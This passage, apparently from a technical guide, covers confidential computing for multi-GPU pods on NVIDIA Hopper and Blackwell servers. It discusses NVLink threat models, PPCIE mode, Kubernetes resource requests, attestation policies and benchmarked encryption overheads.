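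A remote model owner would still need proof that this had happened. The device and the CPU platform produce separate reports, and *Binding TDISP Platform Attestation Reports for Confidential VMs*, a talk by Microsoft's Trikalinou (2025), is about linking them. Feldman-Fitzthum has also presented a plan to extend Trustee's device attestation to TDISP.

Those links would still depend on a sound CPU report. Someone with a stolen attestation key could sign a false report of a trusted connection to a GPU. Fixing that requires memory encryption that doesn't reveal when data repeats, which Chuang and colleagues describe as an open research problem at the memory sizes servers now use.

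Linux support for attestation is also some way off. *Confidential Devices (TEE I/O)* (Williams, Intel, December 2025) describes the attestation and policy systems for releasing secrets as follow-on work to the kernel changes that trusted I/O needs.

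## Several GPUs in one pod: PCIe, NVLink and NVSwitch

Large models don't fit in one GPU's memory. An H100 has 80 GB, and a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB, so the model server has to split it across at least two H100s. Using two leaves 20 GB for prompts in progress and other working data.

In tensor parallelism, the most common way to split a model, each GPU holds a slice of every layer and computes part of that layer's result. The GPUs then combine their partial results in an all-reduce, and none of them can continue until it finishes. A model roughly the shape of Meta's Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, two all-reduces per layer and 8,192 numbers per token, so each all-reduce combines 16 KB per token. The total is about 2.6 MB per token, or 10.5 GB for a 4,000-token prompt. With two GPUs, each has to send about that much to the other.

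PCIe is too slow for this when the traffic goes through the encrypted staging buffer. At 4 to 10 GB/s, sending 10.5 GB takes between one and three seconds. Servers for large models therefore have a second network, NVLink. *The Life of a Token* (2026) describes PCIe as the general-purpose connection between a server's components, and NVLink as a dedicated connection for fast traffic between GPUs. On Hopper, NVLink carries up to 450 GB/s in each direction, so the same transfer can take about 23 milliseconds. NVSwitch chips join the GPUs' NVLinks so that any GPU can reach any other. NVIDIA's HGX board for Hopper has eight GPUs and four of these switches.

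### What an attacker could do at the links

A GPU in CC mode protects the plaintext in its own memory, but that protection doesn't cover data sent to another GPU. Gu and colleagues warn that an attacker at an NVSwitch or on an NVLink could read or alter the data in transit.

How much an attacker would learn from NVLink traffic depends on the model server. Normally each GPU gets its slice of the weights from the guest VM over PCIe, so NVLink carries mostly intermediate results. These can reveal information about the prompts, and someone who recorded enough of a layer's inputs and outputs could in principle estimate that layer's weights. Some software also copies weights between GPUs to speed up loading, which sends parts of the model itself over NVLink.

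An attacker who can change the data could corrupt a partial result. Every later layer would work from the wrong numbers, and the model's answers would change without any error message.

### Hopper's Protected PCIe mode

In Protected PCIe (PPCIE) mode, the host passes all eight GPUs and all four switches to one guest VM. Traffic between the CPU and each GPU still goes through an encrypted staging buffer, but the GPUs exchange data over NVLink in plaintext. NVIDIA removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance.

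The guest VM's exclusive control of the switches makes up for some of the missing encryption. No other VM has a GPU on the same switches, and the host can't reconfigure them with its own driver while the guest holds them. The mode probably requires the whole board because, if two VMs shared the switches, only the switches' routing settings would keep one VM's plaintext away from the other.

The switches are therefore inside the trusted boundary. A flaw in their firmware could expose the data, so the model owner has to check them as well as the GPUs.

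Exclusive control doesn't stop someone from tapping the wires. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) sets the goal that a device inserted into a bus, such as PCIe or the memory bus, can't leak data. NVLink in PPCIE mode doesn't meet that goal because its traffic is in plaintext. Tapping links this fast would be difficult, though, and on Intel hosts the customer's staff could already use TEE.fail, a cheaper, published attack. Plaintext NVLink therefore adds to a physical risk the model owner already faces.

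PPCIE mode also restricts hardware and software. According to NVIDIA's August 2025 release notes, it works only on air-cooled HGX systems with eight GPUs and supports only NVIDIA's NCCL library for communication between GPUs. CUDA's feature for sharing GPU memory between processes doesn't work, so model servers that use it for their own faster all-reduce have to fall back to NCCL. NCCL 2.26.2 can slow applications by up to 10% in this mode, but version 2.26.3 fixes the problem.

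### Blackwell's encrypted NVLink

Blackwell GPUs encrypt the data they send over NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe a mode in which one confidential VM can have up to eight of these GPUs. The NVSwitches forward only ciphertext, so Kata Containers places them outside the trusted boundary.

The host can then keep control of the switches. Targon, a GPU rental service, tells operators of multi-GPU Blackwell servers to install Fabric Manager, NVIDIA's switch management software, on the host. A hostile host couldn't read the contents of the traffic, but it could still make a switch drop or delay traffic, and it could probably see how much data each GPU sends.

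| | Hopper in PPCIE mode | Blackwell with several GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| CPU–GPU traffic over PCIe | Encrypted | Encrypted |
| GPU–GPU traffic over NVLink | Plaintext | Encrypted |
| NVSwitches | Inside the guest VM's control, trusted | Outside the trusted boundary |
| Node's `nvidia.com/cc.mode` label | `ppcie` | `on` |

### Requesting the GPUs

NVIDIA's *Configuring Multi-GPU Passthrough Support*, a preview of newer documentation, gives this request for a pod on an eight-GPU server:

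```yaml
resources:
  limits:
    nvidia.com/pgpu: "8"
    nvidia.com/nvswitch: "4"
    memory: 128Gi
```

The runtime classes are the same as for one GPU. The memory limit is smaller than the 140 GB model in the example, so a server that reads all the weights into CPU memory before copying them to the GPUs would need a higher limit.

This request suits Hopper, where the pod needs the switches. NVIDIA gives the same manifest for Blackwell, but its sample output lists eight H100s, and neither NVIDIA nor Kata Containers explains whether a Blackwell pod needs the `nvswitch` line. If the host keeps the switches, the node may have none to offer, and Kubernetes would leave the pod in `Pending`. Administrators can check with `kubectl describe node`. If the node offers no `nvidia.com/nvswitch` resources, the Blackwell request should be:

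```yaml
resources:
  limits:
    nvidia.com/pgpu: "8"
    memory: 128Gi
```

NVIDIA's example runs the vector-addition program, which uses only one GPU, so a successful run doesn't show that the GPUs can communicate. NVIDIA expects its usual sample for measuring transfers between GPUs, `p2pBandwidthLatencyTest`, to fail on Hopper in PPCIE mode. A short NCCL all-reduce across all eight GPUs is a better test.

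### Supported GPUs in late 2026

This table combines the support list for version 1.0.0 of the reference architecture, from May 2026, with the draft notes for version 1.1.0:

| GPU | One GPU per pod | Several GPUs per pod | CC mode | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, H200 | Yes | No | `on` | 1.0.0 |
| H100, H200 on an eight-GPU HGX board | No | Yes, all eight | `ppcie` | 1.0.0 |
| B200 | Yes | Yes | `on` | 1.0.0 |
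| RTX Pro 6000 | Yes | No | `on` | 1.0.0 |
| HGX B300 | Yes | Yes | Probably `on` | Draft 1.1.0 |

The two Hopper rows can describe the same server in different modes. The B300's mode is inferred from its design, since NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes the same NVLink encryption on the B200 and B300.

As recently as August 2025, the driver's release notes limited the B200 to one GPU per confidential VM and called the restriction temporary.

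Several single-GPU pods can share a server, despite the stricter wording in NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* mentioned earlier. That wording would be impossible to follow on an eight-GPU server, because single-GPU passthrough allows at most one GPU per confidential VM. The August 2025 driver notes announce support for several confidential VMs on one node, each with one GPU. Lenovo Press' *Implementing NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Lenovo ThinkSystem Servers* allows separate VMs in CC mode and requires a single VM only in PPCIE mode. NVIDIA's configuration template describes a Dell server with eight RTX Pro 6000 cards, all set up for single-GPU passthrough.

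### No half nodes and no shared GPUs

The example model needs two H100s, but NVIDIA supports only one or eight in a confidential Kata pod. Kubernetes doesn't enforce this limit. Its scheduler only compares the number of GPUs requested with the number free, so it would accept a request for two `nvidia.com/pgpu` on a node with two free GPUs. Administrators can block such requests with an admission policy, a rule that Kubernetes applies before it accepts a pod.

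On Blackwell, the requirement to give every GPU on the host to one VM seems to come from the Kata stack more than from the hardware. NVIDIA's reference architecture still requires this for multi-GPU passthrough, but Nertney and Mandakolathur write that "up to eight" GPUs can go to one VM, which suggests that smaller groups are possible.

Conventional virtual machines may be able to use smaller groups of GPUs. The Kubernetes driver for Dynamic Resource Allocation has an alpha feature for KubeVirt that limits GPU requests to partitions managed by Fabric Manager. The switches connect the GPUs in a partition to each other and separate them from the rest. The documentation for confidential Kata pods includes no equivalent feature.

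Pods can't share a GPU either. According to NVIDIA, neither of its two GPU-sharing technologies works in CC mode. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides a card into slices with their own memory and compute cores, and vGPU presents one card to several VMs as virtual GPUs. A vGPU also normally depends on NVIDIA software on the host, which would put the host back in the path between the guest and the GPU.

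MIG looks more compatible with confidential computing, and NVIDIA once planned to combine them. A user in the NVIDIA forum thread *Multi-Tenant Support in NVIDIA Confidential Computing (CC) on a Single GPU* points out that NVIDIA's first white paper on confidential computing showed several tenants on one GPU, but the newer version leaves this out. Gu and colleagues also cite a 2023 NVIDIA patent application for confidential computing with multi-instancing. For now, though, a pod with a 10 GB model takes up a whole 80 GB card.

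### What whole-node allocation costs

A Hopper pod that needs between two and seven GPUs takes eight. One copy of the example model therefore leaves six GPUs idle.

The waste grows when several teams share a cluster. Suppose a company has four eight-GPU Hopper servers and wants to run four confidential pods that need two, two, four and six GPUs. With flexible allocation, these 14 GPUs would fit on two servers. In PPCIE mode the pods occupy all four servers, and 18 of the 32 GPUs are unused.

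The company has several ways to reduce this:

- It can run four copies of the two-GPU model in one pod, if there are enough requests to keep them busy. All four copies share one guest VM, so they shouldn't belong to customers who need protection from each other.
- It can store the weights at 1 byte per parameter. The model then takes up 70 GB and fits on one H100, but only 10 GB is left for everything else, and the lower precision may affect its answers.
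- It can use a B200, which has 183 GB of usable memory in the tests by Asad and Grunseid. The full 140 GB fits on one card, so a single-GPU pod is enough.

On Blackwell servers, small and large pods use the same CC mode, so the scheduling problem is different. If a single-GPU pod runs on each of four B200 servers, 28 GPUs are free, but no server has the eight free GPUs that a large pod needs. Kubernetes tends to spread pods across nodes by default, which makes this more likely. Administrators can reserve some nodes for large pods.

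On Hopper, single-GPU and multi-GPU pods need nodes in different modes, but nodes in both modes offer GPUs as `nvidia.com/pgpu`. A single-GPU pod could therefore land on a PPCIE node, where NVIDIA doesn't support it. A node selector that matches the `nvidia.com/cc.mode.state` label prevents this.

Whole-node pods are also more fragile. If one GPU or switch fails, the node can't satisfy the request and a replacement pod has to wait for another server. HGX firmware 1.6.0 had a fault that could make a GPU or switch disappear from the PCIe bus after a power cycle. NVIDIA fixed this in version 1.7.0 and recommends 1.8.0 or newer.

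Standby capacity is expensive for the same reason. To start a new pod with fresh session keys before the old one stops, the company needs a second server with eight free GPUs.

### Why direct transfers over PCIe fail

iommufd can't yet map the GPUs' memory windows, so other PCIe devices can't access those windows directly. The GPUs can still use the guest's shared memory.

A fix to iommufd wouldn't be enough for a confidential pod, because a GPU's firewall in CC mode blocks outside access to protected memory through these windows. NVIDIA's PPCIE rules also allow direct transfers between GPUs only over NVLink.

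The restriction on direct transfers has little effect on traffic between GPUs in the same pod on HGX servers, because that traffic uses NVLink. The RTX Pro 6000 has no NVLink, so several of these cards in one pod would have to exchange data through the CPU's memory. This may be why NVIDIA supports only one per pod. The restriction on direct transfers matters most for network cards, which normally use them to move data between GPUs in different servers.

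### Checking eight GPUs and four switches

A Hopper pod with eight GPUs depends on 13 pieces of hardware evidence, one from the CPU, eight from the GPUs and four from the switches. NVIDIA extended attestation to the switches when it released PPCIE mode. Each GPU's evidence works as it does in a single-GPU pod.

The release policy has to require every device by name. A policy that checks only `gpu0` would release the model key even if the other seven GPUs had failed. This rule, written in the same form as the earlier single-GPU example, requires all eight:

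```rego
gpus_ok if {
    every i in numbers.range(0, 7) {
        name := sprintf("gpu%d", [i])
        input.submods[name]["ear.status"] == "affirming"
    }
}
```

If a GPU is missing from the token, the rule fails, which is the safe result. Users should check the device names against a real token.

On Hopper, the policy also has to cover the four switches, because they handle plaintext. NVIDIA's Trustee instructions mention GPU evidence but not switch evidence, so a model owner should confirm that the token contains a result for each switch. Otherwise, the owner is trusting switches that nobody has checked. Even passing results for all eight GPUs and four switches don't show that the GPUs connect only to those switches. The verifier would also have to check how the devices are connected.

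Blackwell needs fewer checks because the switches carry only ciphertext. The policy still has to require all the GPUs, since each one holds part of the model in plaintext during computation.

More devices also make the token longer, and NVIDIA cites PPCIE guests as a case where it can become too long for an HTTP header. Many web servers accept about 8 KB by default, which is roughly 630 bytes for each of 13 devices. A detailed list of claims and measurements can easily exceed that.

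The resulting failure is confusing because the request for the model key can fail even when all the hardware passes its checks. The operator has to restart Trustee after changing the `verbose_token` setting described earlier, and should then retest the policy with a setup that includes one GPU deliberately out of compliance.

### How much encrypted NVLink slows things down

In a June 2026 benchmark, Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of Blackwell's NVLink encryption. They compared a confidential VM with an ordinary VM on an Intel server with eight B200s, using the same disks and GPUs for both. They tested conventional VMs rather than Kata pods, but the GPUs encrypt the links, so the link results should also apply to Kata pods.

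They first tested the links between four GPUs:

| Test | Result with encryption |
|---|---|
| Copies by the GPUs' copy engines | 11–12% less bandwidth |
| Copies by the GPUs' compute cores | 18% less bandwidth |
| NCCL all-reduce | 156 GB/s instead of 185, or 16% less |
| NCCL all-to-all, in which every GPU sends different data to every other | 130 GB/s instead of 149, or 13% less |
| Median delay for a short write | 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7 |

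The paper gives the loss as 10% for both NCCL tests, but its own bandwidth figures produce the larger losses in the table.

A model server loses less than this because it spends only part of its time sending data between GPUs. Asad and Grunseid ran MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model, split across all eight GPUs. With 32 simultaneous requests, 1,024 input tokens and 2,048 output tokens, throughput fell by about 3%. With the model split across four GPUs, throughput fell by 1.5%.

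The loss was larger with shorter answers, at 14.4% for 256 output tokens. This is because the GPUs exchange the most data while they process the prompt, which takes a larger share of the total time when the answer is short. A service that classifies documents in a few words could therefore lose much more than one that writes long replies.

These percentages are imprecise. Single runs of the same eight-GPU test gave losses of 4.8% and 1.1%, and two sets of five runs gave 3.6% and 2.8%. The trend with answer length is much larger than this noise, but differences of one or two points between single runs mean little.

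The loss also depends on how the server splits the model across GPUs. When two GPUs shared each attention calculation, the loss rose from 9.0% with 4,000 input tokens to 14.5% with 32,000. In another test, each GPU handled attention for its own requests, and the GPUs exchanged data only for the model's experts, which are specialised sub-networks spread across the GPUs. In that test, the loss fell from 11.1% to 1.9% over the same range. Asad and Grunseid recommend the second arrangement for long prompts. Their two tests used different models, number formats and numbers of GPUs, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

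Four GPUs produced 94% as many tokens per second as eight. A pod that has to take a whole server could therefore serve nearly twice as many tokens by running two four-GPU copies of the model instead of one eight-GPU copy, although Asad and Grunseid didn't test two copies at once.

Training exchanges more data between GPUs and slows down more. A training step took 13% longer for a 41-billion-parameter model in a 16-bit format, 24% longer for the same model in an 8-bit format, and 11% longer for a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of the slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Their headline range for training, 10–13%, leaves out the 8-bit result.

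*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee et al., 2025) estimated these overheads before suitable hardware was available. It studied training in which each GPU has a full copy of the model and the GPUs combine their updates after every batch. Lee and colleagues wrote their own AES-GCM encryption code to imitate several protected GPUs. When they checked it against one real H100 in CC mode, training times differed by 13–16% for two image models and by an average of 1.3% for two language models. They identified encrypted transfers between GPUs as the bottleneck.

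That single-GPU check couldn't test the most important part of the emulation, the traffic between GPUs. The study also modelled encryption in software, while a B200 has built-in support for encrypting NVLink, so its conclusions are useful as history but a poor guide to Blackwell's performance. They also don't apply to Hopper's PPCIE mode, which doesn't encrypt NVLink traffic.

### Racks and pods on several nodes

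A single server is enough for many large models. Eight B200s have about 1,460 GB of usable memory, so a model with a trillion parameters at 1 byte each fits in one confidential pod and leaves about 460 GB free. Larger models, and most large training runs, need more GPUs than one server has.

NVIDIA's rack-scale systems extend NVLink beyond a single server. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes the GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs in 18 compute trays. Every GPU has 18 NVLink ports, one to each of the rack's 18 switch chips, and can exchange up to 1.8 TB/s with the others. Each tray has four GPUs and two CPUs and normally runs its own operating system, so Kubernetes would treat the rack as 18 nodes. A pod runs on one node, so even with full support it could use at most four of the 72 GPUs.

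The Kata stack doesn't support this rack. Its Grace CPUs are Arm processors with neither SEV-SNP nor TDX, and NVIDIA's confidential runtime classes require one or the other.

The next generation is meant to offer confidential computing across a rack. VentureBeat reported that the Vera Rubin NVL72, which NVIDIA announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as well as the NVLink network. NVIDIA advertises performance close to that of an unencrypted system. But as of late 2026, the Kata stack can't yet use this feature. Version 1.0.0 of the reference architecture for Kata doesn't include Rubin GPUs or Vera CPUs, and NVIDIA's draft notes for version 1.1.0 add only the HGX B300.

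The other option is to split a model or training job among several pods on ordinary servers. GPU clusters usually connect servers through InfiniBand or fast Ethernet and use GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. NVIDIA lists GPUDirect RDMA as incompatible with CC mode. The data has to take a longer route:

1. The sending GPU encrypts the data and puts it in the staging buffer.
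2. The guest VM decrypts it in private memory.
3. Software in the guest encrypts it again for the network, because the host controls the network card.
4. The receiving guest decrypts it, encrypts it for its own GPU and passes it through a second staging buffer.

The staging buffer limits transfer speed even if the network is faster. For comparison, the Alps supercomputer has a 200 Gbit/s network card for each GPU, which can carry 25 GB/s. A B200's staging buffer handles about 10 GB/s, and other CPU–GPU traffic has to share it. Asad and Grunseid expect this limit to make it harder to run prompt processing and text generation on separate servers, because the servers have to exchange large amounts of working data, but they didn't measure the effect. They expect TDISP to restore direct transfers eventually, though both the GPU and the network card would have to support it.

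Each pod also has its own guest VM and must pass attestation separately. Before two pods exchange parts of a model, each needs proof that the other has passed. For example, Trustee can release a shared key only to approved pods, which then use it to recognise each other and encrypt their traffic. NVIDIA's reference architecture has no ready-made setup for this, so anyone who needs several confidential pods to act as one system has to build and test it themselves.
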